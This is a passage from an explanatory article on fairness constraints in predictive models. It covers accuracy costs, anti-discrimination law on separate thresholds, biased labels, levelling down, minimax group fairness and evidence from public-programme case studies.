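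| COMPAS, four conditions | 61% | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Income, no constraint | 79% | 25 | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| Income, equalized odds | 78% | 12 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| Income, four conditions | 69% | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

Narrowing the gaps in error rates lowered accuracy by about one point in both datasets. Adding the other conditions lowered it by another six to nine points. A better algorithm would hardly help, because even a search that used the outcomes in the test data reached only 62% and 69% accuracy.

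On the income data, the gap in false omission rates, which was unconstrained, also nearly tripled. Jiang and Dobriban then constrained that gap along with the gaps in true positive rates and precision, limiting each to ten points. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in false positive rates, now unconstrained, rose from 9 points to 57. An institution that adds constraints as a precaution can end up with a model that is much less accurate and still very unequal by another measure.

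### The law on separate thresholds

Post-processing with separate thresholds treats two people with the same risk differently because of their group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. In the student example under equal opportunity, a student in B with a risk of 0.6 is always flagged, while a student in A with the same risk is flagged two thirds of the time.

The clearest legal ban on separate thresholds is in US employment law, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using "different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from treating applicants differently by race or sex, among other traits.

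For public schools, the main obstacle is the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It requires any use of race to be narrowly tailored, which made Wisconsin's use of race hard to defend. The test for sex is somewhat less strict. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 extends the ban on racial discrimination to private schools that take federal money. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, reasoning in part that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants comes at the expense of others. A tutoring programme with a fixed number of places is also zero-sum, so a racial threshold for it would be very hard to defend.

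Constrained training is legally safer than separate thresholds because the finished model can apply one rule to everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out promotion exam results because of their racial pattern. The Court added that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training a model under a constraint is analogous to designing a test, while changing thresholds by group after seeing the scores is more like altering the results. A court could still object to a model whose designers chose its weights to change racial outcomes.

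But US law also gives employers a reason to reduce gaps between groups, although a weaker one than before. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a group without sufficient justification. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing this doctrine, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that it funds. Neither step repealed the disparate impact provision in employment law, which workers can still enforce in court.

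The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion and health, though not on sex. Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, which include several used in education, process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data would not do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. This exception suits constrained training better than separate thresholds, because separate thresholds need each person's group for every prediction. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education.

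Separate thresholds can be unlawful even when processing the data is permitted. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans less favourable treatment in education, employment and services because of ethnic origin. It lets member states adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has read similar provisions on sex narrowly. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in departments where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that left room to consider each candidate individually. A fixed threshold for each group looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* because it leaves no room for individual consideration.

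## When a constraint costs no accuracy

The prices in the previous section assume a district that knows its students' true risks. Under that assumption, a constraint can never raise accuracy. It only removes classifiers from consideration, and the best of those that remain cannot beat the best of the full set:

highest accuracy among classifiers that meet the constraint ≤ highest accuracy among all classifiers

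Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, set out this argument before disputing what people conclude from it. The inequality always holds, but both sides must measure accuracy in the same way and on the same people. To conclude that a constraint cannot improve a real district's predictions, one also has to assume that:

1. the recorded outcomes are the true ones,
2. future students resemble the students in the training data, and
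3. training without the constraint finds the most accurate model.

### Wrong records

Suppose the district wrongly records half of the dropouts in group B as transfers to another school. To isolate the effect of this error, assume the groups are otherwise identical, unlike in the usual example. Each has 500 high-risk students, of whom 400 drop out, and 500 low-risk students, of whom 100 drop out. The records are correct for group A, but for group B they show only 200 high-risk and 50 low-risk dropouts.

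Ordinary training flags the high-risk students in A and nobody in B, where only 40% of high-risk students seem to drop out. An equal opportunity constraint changes this, even though the district checks it against the same faulty records:

| Classifier | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: flag high-risk students in A only | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity: flag high-risk students in both groups | 72.5% | 80% |

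The district would think that the constraint had cost five points of accuracy, when it had gained fifteen.

This works because the recording error hides the same share of B's dropouts at both levels of risk. Flagging all high-risk students therefore catches 80% of the recorded dropouts in each group, which satisfies the constraint. A classifier that flagged no one in B would have to flag no one in A either. Measured against the records, each percentage point of true positive rate adds 3.75 correct predictions in A and loses 1.25 in B, so flagging raises overall accuracy.

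Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that equal opportunity recovers the most accurate classifier under these conditions:

- The best classifier flags the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, so the base rates are equal.
- Its errors are equally common among flagged and unflagged people.
- The records mislabel a random share ν of the people in B who have the outcome, and no one else.
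- With r for B's share of the population, (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0.

In the example, r and ν are 0.5 and η is 0.2, so the last expression equals 0.2. If B had more than three times as many students as A, the expression would be negative and the constrained search would flag nobody. Blum and Stangl also allow for records that omit some people in B, at random among those with the same outcome. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the result holds for any rate of omissions and wrong labels that leaves some correct positive records for B. The proof assumes unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other populations and types of model, if the best classifier is itself fair and robust.

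Equalized odds works less well against wrong labels. The 200 high-risk dropouts whom the district recorded as transfers count as false positives, so the recorded false positive rate is 40% in B and 20% in A. To match the rates, the district would have to flag another 100 students in A who would stay. True accuracy would be 75%, which is better than without a constraint but worse than under equal opportunity. Demographic parity would select the 80% classifier in this example, because wrong labels don't change how many students are high-risk. But it fails when the records omit dropouts, and Blum and Stangl also consider it inadequate.

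A simpler remedy is to count each recorded dropout in B three times during training, so that dropouts make up half the total weight in B, as they do in A. Ordinary training then flags the right students. Blum and Stangl show that this reweighting can fail when the records contain both wrong labels and omissions, because the two errors can leave the overall dropout rate looking correct.

The main difficulty is that the records would look the same if students in B really dropped out half as often. In that case, the constraint would lower true accuracy from 77.5% to 72.5%. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates for some settings, citing evidence that groups with similar rates of certain offences have very different arrest rates. The district would need comparable outside evidence, for example from tracing a sample of the supposed transfers. If it could trace them all, it could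 correct the records and would not need a constraint for this purpose.

### Judging models by the true outcomes

Experiments can test how label errors affect measured accuracy by using data for which the true outcomes are known. Wick and colleagues treated the rearrests in the COMPAS data as true, removed some defendants so that both groups had the same rearrest rate, and added simulated errors to the labels. They then trained ordinary models and models that aimed to flag both groups at equal rates. The fairer models often seemed less accurate when scored on the faulty labels. They were more accurate on the original labels, and their advantage grew with the number of errors.

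When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference in rearrest rates between groups, the fairness methods lowered accuracy even on the original labels when label errors were rare, and raised it only once errors were common enough. Whether a constraint helped therefore depended on the amount of label error relative to the real difference between groups.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tests a range of fairness methods on data containing real human errors. Participants in an earlier study guessed whether each of 856 students would pass a course. The paper trains models on these guesses and tests them against both the guesses and the actual results. Fairer models predicted the guesses less accurately but the actual results more accurately. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a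 similar reversal on this data, where the guesses were biased against male students.

A school that had the actual results would train on them, so it wouldn't need the constraint these experiments test. The experiments are more relevant to hiring or admissions, where past human judgments may be the only labels available. In those cases, however, nobody can check whether the constraint made the predictions more accurate.

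### Accurate about the wrong thing

A record can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a healthcare system meant to find patients with high medical needs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) explains that the system predicted healthcare costs instead, and so favoured white patients over Black ones. A model can predict costs very accurately and still rank patients badly by need. A constraint might correct part of the error, but predicting a direct measure of illness would address the cause.

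*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always measured against a variable that someone chose. For example, an employer might use applicants' similarity to current employees as a proxy for being a good employee. A fairness constraint can make a model worse at predicting that similarity but better at predicting who will be a good employee.

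This answers the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, which a single counterexample refutes. But calling the trade-off a myth goes too far. In the student example, the records are correct and dropping out is exactly what the district wants to predict, yet equal opportunity lowers accuracy by two points and equalized odds by eight. Cofone also argues that conditions such as equalized odds already include accuracy and so cannot conflict with it. But these conditions only require error rates to be equal across groups, and the rates can still be high. A classifier that flags nobody satisfies them. Cofone does accept that trade-offs can occur in particular situations and proposes a test for identifying them.

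Another way to remove the trade-off is to measure accuracy on data from an imagined fair world. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that there are ideal data distributions on which a fair classifier is also the most accurate. It does not show that any real population has such a distribution.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, describe a fair world, in which belonging to a group has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through something else, such as income. Base rates are then equal, so equal error rates no longer conflict with equal precision. They transform real data to approximate this world. In simulations and on US mortgage data, they could then enforce fairness without losing predictive performance. But nobody knows what would have happened to the mortgage applicants in a fair world,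 so the mortgage result depends on assumptions about cause and effect.

This approach treats false records the same as true records of unjust outcomes, though the two call for different responses. If poverty makes more students in A drop out, a model that predicted the dropout rate of a fairer world would miss some of the students who actually leave. A tutoring programme needs to identify those students. The case for asking how applicants would have done without past discrimination is stronger in college admissions, but it concerns what the college should reward, not how accurately it predicts grades.

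### Unrepresentative data

The training data may also contain too few people of a certain kind. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested how much this matters using data on students in a Portuguese course and two online courses, where men and women had nearly the same pass rates. They damaged the training data in four ways, with men as the disadvantaged group. They then trained models with and without corrections and tested them on undamaged data.

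| Damage to the training data | Effect on ordinary training | Best correction | Correction that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some men's results lowered, so that more seem to fail | Large loss of accuracy and fairness | Changing uncertain predictions to equalize predicted pass rates | Adjusting predictions for equalized odds while keeping calibration, which had no effect or did harm |
| Random men missing | Almost none | Not tested | Not tested |
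| Weaker men more often missing | Small, if the records predict results well | Reweighting the training examples | Changing labels or predictions to equalize pass rates |
| Passing men and failing women missing | Small, if the records predict results well | Reweighting the training examples | Changing labels or predictions to equalize pass rates |

Several corrections improved accuracy and fairness together, and Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off when the test data are fair. This result is partly due to their selecting courses in which the groups did about equally well, so making predictions more equal usually brought them closer to the actual results. They also excluded the original version of the Portuguese course, where pass rates differed by 5.7 points, from their comparison of corrections.

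The last column is more informative for a district. When weaker men were missing, the men in the training data looked better than men in general. Methods that could only move predictions in men's favour then created a new gap against women. Wick and colleagues found similar overcorrection when they left out members of the protected group who had positive labels. Two fairness methods enforced equal flagging rates on this skewed sample, so they favoured the protected group and lost accuracy. A third method avoided the problem by enforcing equal rates on a larger, representative set of people, for whom it did not need outcome labels.

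### Better data instead of a constraint

A gap can also come from too few examples or uninformative records. The split of prediction error into bias, variance and noise by Chen and colleagues suggests a different remedy for each:

- If the gap comes from bias, the type of model suits one group better than the other, and a more flexible model may help.
- If it comes from variance, the district needs more training examples, especially from the group with less reliable predictions.
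- If it comes from noise, only new information about the students can close it without making someone's predictions worse.

More training data can greatly reduce the gap in error rates between groups. When Chen and colleagues predicted who earned more than $50,000, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between women and men by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates would remain.

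To find out what information was missing, they looked for groups of people in which the gap in errors between women and men was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that more detailed job categories for managers might reduce the difference.

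In the usual student example, the errors are all noise. Suppose counsellors interview the 800 low scorers in B and identify 100 whose risk of dropping out is actually 60%. Flagging these students catches 60 more dropouts and adds 40 false alarms. The true positive rate in B rises from 60% to 90%, the same as in A, and overall accuracy rises from 78% to 79%. This improvement requires counsellors' time for the interviews.

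By Elzayn and Goldin's identity, better predictions shrink the total gap between groups, but new information can still widen a particular gap if it mainly improves predictions for the group that already had better ones. A district that has to assign tutoring places next month may also have no time to collect more data. Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest when training data are scarce, because a constraint may then reduce accuracy to close a gap that more data would have reduced anyway.

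### Models with equal accuracy

Even with perfect data, several models may be equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. Suppose the interviews had instead identified 100 low scorers in B with a risk of exactly 50%. Flagging them would produce 50 correct flags and 50 false alarms, so accuracy would be 78% whether or not the district flagged them. But flagging them would raise the true positive rate in B from 60% to 85%. A constraint that made the district flag them would therefore reduce the gap with A from 30 points to 5 without lowering accuracy.

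Ordinary training does not favor the model with the smaller gap, and it may not find the most accurate model. Defrance and colleagues cite research in which careful tuning of a model's settings improved fairness without reducing performance. In their own tests on US census data about public health insurance, one method that penalizes unfairness performed as well as the unconstrained model at every limit they set on the gap between groups in average scores among people with the outcome. Performance here means the chance that a model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. It was 81.2% for both models.

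The result was less favourable for yes-or-no decisions. When Defrance and colleagues limited differences in flagging rates between combinations of sex, age and race, the same method could not meet the two tighter limits. Separate thresholds met the tightest limit with 78.3% accuracy, half a percentage point below the unconstrained model.

Two models that seem equally accurate may not be, because with 2,000 test students the margin of error on an accuracy of 78% is about 1.8 points. And if the district compares fifty models and picks the one with the smallest gap, that gap is probably small partly by chance. The district should therefore choose a model using one set of records and measure its accuracy and gap on another.

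## Equality reached by making predictions worse

When neither better data nor an equally accurate model can close a gap, someone's predictions have to get worse. In the student example, the most accurate classifier with equal true positive rates is 76% accurate, compared with 78% without the constraint. It no longer flags 200 high scorers in A, 120 of whom will drop out, and it finds the same dropouts in B as before. Closing a gap by making one group worse off and no one better off is called levelling down.

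Levelling up would raise B's true positive rate to A's 90%. The students in B who are still unflagged all have low scores, and one in ten of them will drop out. To find 60 more dropouts, the district would have to flag 600 more students, 540 of them needlessly, and accuracy would fall to 54%. Levelling up is worth doing only if missing a dropout is at least nine times as bad as a needless flag.

### Why the most accurate fix takes something away

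Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, attribute levelling down, or reaching equality by making predictions worse for some people, to fairness conditions that require equal rates without specifying how high they should be. Equal opportunity, for example, is satisfied whether the true positive rate is 60% in both groups or 90% in both. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the condition. Accuracy falls least when the predictions that change are those the model is least sure of, and both groups have some of these. As a result, the chosen model usually flags more people in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one.

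An imagined lung-cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients illustrates the harm of reaching equality by making predictions worse. Developers could relabel uncertain Black patients as high risk, accepting some needless scans to catch more cancers. At some point, relabelling more of them would reduce accuracy too much. The developers could still close the rest of the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but this would only make the system miss more cancers in white patients, without helping Black patients.

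Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The rate being equalized rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. This alone doesn't prove that the loss was avoidable, but fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, which hides the loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate for every group.

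A legal settlement can permit levelling down too. In 2022, Meta agreed with the US Justice Department to make the audience for housing ads more closely match the mix of eligible users. Suppose men and women should each supply half of an ad's views, but it gets 4,000 from men and 6,000 from women. Meta could comply by adding 2,000 views from men or by removing 2,000 from women. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without Meta's system. The system narrowed the differences, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

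### The levelling-down objection

The philosophical objection, associated with Derek Parfit, is older than fairness constraints and targets the view that inequality is bad in itself:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it improves a situation in at least one respect.
2. Levelling down removes inequality, so it would be an improvement in one respect.
3. But a change that is better for no one is not an improvement in any respect.
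4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still be wrong overall. This is a reasonable answer to Parfit, but it doesn't support a constraint with zero slack, under which accuracy matters only for choosing among the models that achieve equality. People who value both equality and welfare have more reason to allow some slack.

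Baumann suggests requiring equal benefits across groups, as long as no group receives less than it would without the constraint. If the benefit is measured by the true positive rate, this condition rules out the classifier with 76% accuracy in the student example and leaves levelling up, which has 54% accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can express contempt for the people it is meant to treat equally. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971). The closure gave Black residents no pool to use and made clear that the city would rather have no public pools than integrated ones.

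### When taking something away is defensible

Of the 200 students in A who lose their flags, 80 were going to stay in school. If a flag brings stigma or a separate classroom, as it did for some students in Wisconsin, these 80 are better off without it. The change then helps some students in A at the expense of others. Levelling up looks worse in such a programme, because it would give 540 needless flags to the group it is supposed to help.

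Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) prove in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that when places are limited, doing the most for the worst-off group makes the harm equal across groups. If one group were still better off, moving some of its places to the worst-off group would help that group further. Suppose the district has exactly 800 tutoring places, the number it fills now. Moving 150 of them from high scorers in A to low scorers in B gives both groups a true positive rate of 67.5%. Tutoring then reaches 90 fewer of A's dropouts and 15 more of B's. A's loss is much larger than B's gain, but B does benefit, whereas levelling down would leave 200 places empty.

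Goethals and colleagues also found that the accuracy lost by enforcing equality depends on how many places are available. The loss was typically largest when the number of places was close to the number of people an unconstrained model would select, and smaller when places were much scarcer or more plentiful.

The third defence is that equality now can lead to something better later. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts had ruled on same-sex marriage. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this as levelling down in the service of equality because it was temporary and meant to extend marriage. A developer could likewise withhold a model's full accuracy until the model works for every group. But they find that developers rarely have such a plan, and conclude that only levelling up is satisfactory. That conclusion is convincing for cancer screening,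 where a missed case is far worse than a needless scan, but too strong for programmes that have a fixed number of places or where being flagged is harmful.

### Improving the worst-served group

Another approach is to make predictions as good as possible for whichever group has the worst ones. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, look for the model h that achieves

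min over h of max over g of error(h, g)

where error(h, g) is the error in group g. No group does worse under this model than under one with equal errors. If every group has error e in the equal model, then e is also that model's largest error. The largest error in the minimax model is at most e, so every group's error is at most e.

In the student example, the original classifier is already the minimax solution, because A's 28% error rate is all noise. To equalize accuracy, the district would have to add 120 errors in B, which would help no one in A.

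Diana and colleagues find the minimax model with a game between a learner and a regulator:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Train the model with the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × error), where η sets the step size, so that groups with more errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The final classifier picks at random among the models from all rounds.

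With K groups, the worst group's error comes within ε of the lowest possible after ln K/(2ε²) rounds. For two groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 3,500 rounds. Like the guarantee for the reductions method, this guarantee assumes that every round finds the best model.

On COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex, the highest error in any group was about 32.5%. A method that equalized errors raised them to 38–39% in every group, so even the worst-served group got less accurate predictions. These figures are for the training data.

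Martinez and colleagues adjust the weights differently and also exclude any model if another does better for one group without doing worse for the rest. They predicted deaths in intensive care for eight groups, defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 19.0% to 72.6%, while average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 76.2%. Sampling the groups equally raised the worst group's accuracy to 66.8%, with an average of 79.4%, so most of the gain was possible without the minimax method. When they predicted income with logistic regression, accuracy for men, the group with lower accuracy, rose only from 80.5% to 81.0%.

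With more than two groups, several models can tie for the lowest worst-group error. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks these ties by minimizing the second-highest group error, then the third, and so on. *OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit paper, notes that ordinary training sometimes already achieves the lowest worst-group error, in which case worst-group methods change nothing.

### Worst-group training for neural networks

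*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applies the same formula to neural networks, using average loss instead of the error rate. Worst-group training, like a constraint on error rates, has nothing left to improve once a large network fits the training data perfectly. Stopping training early or strongly penalizing large parameters prevents the perfect fit.

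They tested this on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences. The groups combined the correct answer with a misleading cue. For example, only 1,387 of 162,770 celebrity photographs showed blond men, so a network could learn to treat being male as a sign of dark hair. The table gives accuracy in the worst group on new data:

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, full length | Worst-group training, stopped early |
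|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or land bird | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy with early stopping was one to four points lower than with ordinary training. The gains were large compared with this loss, but they come from tasks where a misleading cue caused the errors and a better rule was available. A school whose records contain too little information about a group can't expect the same result.

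### When a noisy group takes over

Worst-group training gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, even if much of that loss comes from noise that no model can predict. A group with noisy outcomes can therefore dominate training even when little of its error is avoidable.

Suppose a model predicts whether students will drop out using only whether they are often absent. Group A has 1,000 students, half of them often absent. Of the often-absent students, 60% drop out, compared with 40% of the rest. Group B has 10,000 students, 2,000 of them often absent, and the dropout rate is 10% whether or not students are often absent.

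| | Errors in A | Errors in B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 500 (50%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Flag students who are often absent | 400 (40%) | 2,600 (26%) |

Worst-group training selects the second rule, which makes 1,600 more errors in B to avoid 100 in A. If the model were given each student's group, it could use a different rule for each group. Otherwise, the district could compare how far each rule raises a group's error rate above the lowest achievable for that group. The first rule adds 10 percentage points in A, and the second adds 16 in B.

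Bad data in a small group causes a similar problem. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) points out that an attacker who can corrupt a small share of the training data can force a high error rate on a group that makes up about the same share. The minimax objective then depends on that group.

### Measuring benefit instead of errors

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, assign a benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome and average it within each group. An egalitarian measure is based on the gap between these averages, a Rawlsian measure (after the philosopher John Rawls) is based on the average of the worst-off group, and a prioritarian measure gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off groups. They prove that under all three, the rules with the best trade-off between fairness and the decision maker's aims use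 a separate threshold for each group. Some of these thresholds are upper limits, so the rule selects people in the group with lower chances of success and passes over those with higher chances.

One of their examples could describe a treatment that is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so with no fairness aim it would treat everyone with at least a 33% chance of being sick. Under the egalitarian measure, ordinary thresholds can reduce the gap to 0.18. For a smaller gap, the best rule treats people in one group only if their chance of being sick is *below* a limit.

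The thresholds show that this is a form of levelling down. At a gap of 0.18, the rule already treats everyone in the better-off group, including people it will probably harm. The only way left to lower that group's average is to stop treating those who would gain most. Under the Rawlsian measure, there is no reason to do so in this example, because harming the better-off group doesn't help the worse-off one.

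Wilms and Heitz also examined a model trained for accuracy and equal flagging rates without access to people's sex. It still behaved roughly as if it used separate thresholds for women and men. Their theorem covers one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

### Limits on gaps or minimum standards

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing limits on the gaps between groups with minimum standards, such as a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group. Flagging fewer people in the better-served group does not help meet such a standard. Diana and colleagues had already built an algorithm for this kind of problem. It minimizes overall error while keeping every group's error below a cap.

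Here is the most accurate classifier under each rule in the student example:

| Rule | True positive rate in A, B | Dropouts found | Needless flags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 60% | 480 | 320 | 78% |
| Gap of at most 20 points | 80%, 60% | 440 | 293 | 77.3% |
| No gap | 60%, 60% | 360 | 240 | 76% |
| No gap, all 800 places filled | 67.5%, 67.5% | 405 | 395 | 70.5% |
| At least 70% in each group | 90%, 70% | 500 | 500 | 70% |
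| At least 90% in each group | 90%, 90% | 540 | 860 | 54% |

The gap limits preserve more accuracy than the minimum standards, but they find fewer dropouts than the original classifier. The minimum standards find more dropouts than the original but also produce many more needless flags. A minimum standard is the better choice for a programme with cheap help and plenty of room, though it can leave a large gap between groups. For example, a minimum of 60% would allow the original gap of 30 points.

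To prevent leveling down, the standard has to be an absolute level. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, warn that requiring an equal share of each group to reach some minimum can still lead to leveling down, because the requirement would be met if that share were lowered to the same value in every group.

A minimum can also be impossible to meet. If the district wanted to find at least 70% of the dropouts in each group and leave at least 70% of the other students unflagged, no classifier using the current scores could meet both standards in group A. A classifier that leaves 70% of the other students in A unflagged can find at most 67.5% of the dropouts there. The district would have to lower one of the standards or collect better information about students in A.

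## Measured costs in public programmes

Most of the accuracy losses described so far come from the student example or from datasets that researchers reuse. Public agencies can usually help only a fixed number of people, so they care less about overall accuracy than about how many of the people they select need the help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much requiring equal true positive rates lowers that number, and found almost no reduction.

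### Four lists of fixed length

Three of the four cases come from work with governments. The fourth is a hypothetical programme that uses public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers ask for classroom donations.

| Programme | Predicted outcome | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
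| Housing inspection, San Jose, California | Violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students old for their grade, and others |
| Help with classroom appeals, DonorsChoose | Appeal not fully funded in four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer schools and others |

Because each programme is meant to help people, the study compares the groups' true positive rates, which it calls recall, as a ratio. It uses precision to measure accuracy. In a list of fixed length, each extra true positive means one fewer false positive and one fewer missed case, so the list with the highest precision also has the highest accuracy and the highest overall true positive rate.

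The adjustment is a version of separate thresholds that keeps the list the same length:

1. Rank the people in each group by risk score.
2. For each person, calculate the true positive rate the group would have if its list ended there.
3. Merge the groups in order of that rate and fill the places from the top.
4. Count the places each group received, and give it the same number in the next cohort, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

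To imitate real use, the researchers trained models on one cohort, used the next to choose a model and divide the places, then retrained and measured the results on a later cohort. They repeated this over five cohorts in El Salvador, nine in San Jose and ten in each of the other two cases.

Before the adjustment, the true positive rate in Kansas was 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the gap reached 250%. These ratios look large partly because the lists are short, which keeps the true positive rates low. In El Salvador, about 75,000 of the 300,000 students in a yearly cohort leave school, and a list of 10,000 with a precision of around 50% includes only 7% of those who leave. A gap of 250% could therefore mean rates of 4% and 14%.

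The adjustment removed most of these gaps, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every case. One point is equivalent to five people in Kansas and 100 students in El Salvador. None of the differences in precision was statistically significant (p-values from 0.47 to 0.84). With five to ten cohorts per case, the tests can't rule out a small loss of precision, and the size of the differences is better evidence than the p-values. In one Kansas cohort, where the researchers adjusted every model they had trained, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

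The adjustment equalised results less consistently for small groups. When the researchers split the Kansas data into Black, white and Hispanic groups, the adjustment brought Black and white people close to parity in later cohorts. The results for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more.

In an earlier project, described in *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) also found that equalizing true positive rates across groups lowered accuracy only slightly. They were helping the Los Angeles City Attorney choose 150 people for whom staff would prepare social services in case those people were arrested again.

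Ghani summed up the four-programme study by saying "You actually can get both" in the university's announcement, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate* (Aupperlee, 2021). The study itself claims only that its four cases are counterexamples to the belief that fairness must greatly reduce accuracy.

### Why a short list makes equality cheap

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that short lists are part of the explanation. When a programme can reach only the people at greatest risk, many others just below the cut-off need help almost as much, so swapping some people in one group for some in the other changes precision very little.

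The student example shows this in an extreme form, because all 800 high scorers have the same 60% risk. Suppose the district has 200, 600 or 800 tutoring places and fills all of them. The highest precision it can reach under each condition is:

| Places | No constraint | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
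| 600 | 60% | 60% | 52.2% | 51.7% |
| 800 | 60% | 50.6% | 49.5% | 47.5% |

With 200 places, none of the conditions lowers precision. Requiring equal true positive rates doesn't lower it until there are more than 600 places. At 600, all 200 high scorers in B and 400 of those in A have a place, so any extra places for B go to students with a 10% risk. The other two conditions require more places for B, so its high scorers run out before the total reaches 600.

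This remains a hypothesis about the real programmes. Rodolfa and colleagues varied the length of the Kansas list and found no loss of precision at any length they tried. They expect precision to fall more where the records predict much less well for one group, since the programme would then have to go further down that group's ranking to find enough people in need.

### What failed on the same lists

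The low cost belongs to separate thresholds, and other methods did much worse. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tried several on the same four cases:

- Removing the group from the model's inputs helped somewhat in El Salvador and with the classroom appeals, did nothing in San Jose and made the Kansas gap slightly worse.
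- Resampling the training data, in six different ways, had inconsistent effects. No version produced equal rates in Kansas or San Jose.
- Training under the constraint of Zafar and colleagues narrowed the gap slightly in three cases and widened it in El Salvador.
- Choosing the fairest of many ordinary models removed the gap for classroom appeals, but at the cost of nearly half the precision. In Kansas a gap of 27% remained even after a large loss.

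Constrained training did poorly because it equalizes error rates at the model's own decision boundary, while a programme with 500 places sets its cut-off much higher in the ranking. Nothing in training limits the gap in error rates between groups at that higher cut-off. Lamba and colleagues stress that the method may work well where the number of places isn't fixed. They left out the reductions method because the available software produces yes-or-no predictions and a programme needs a ranking.

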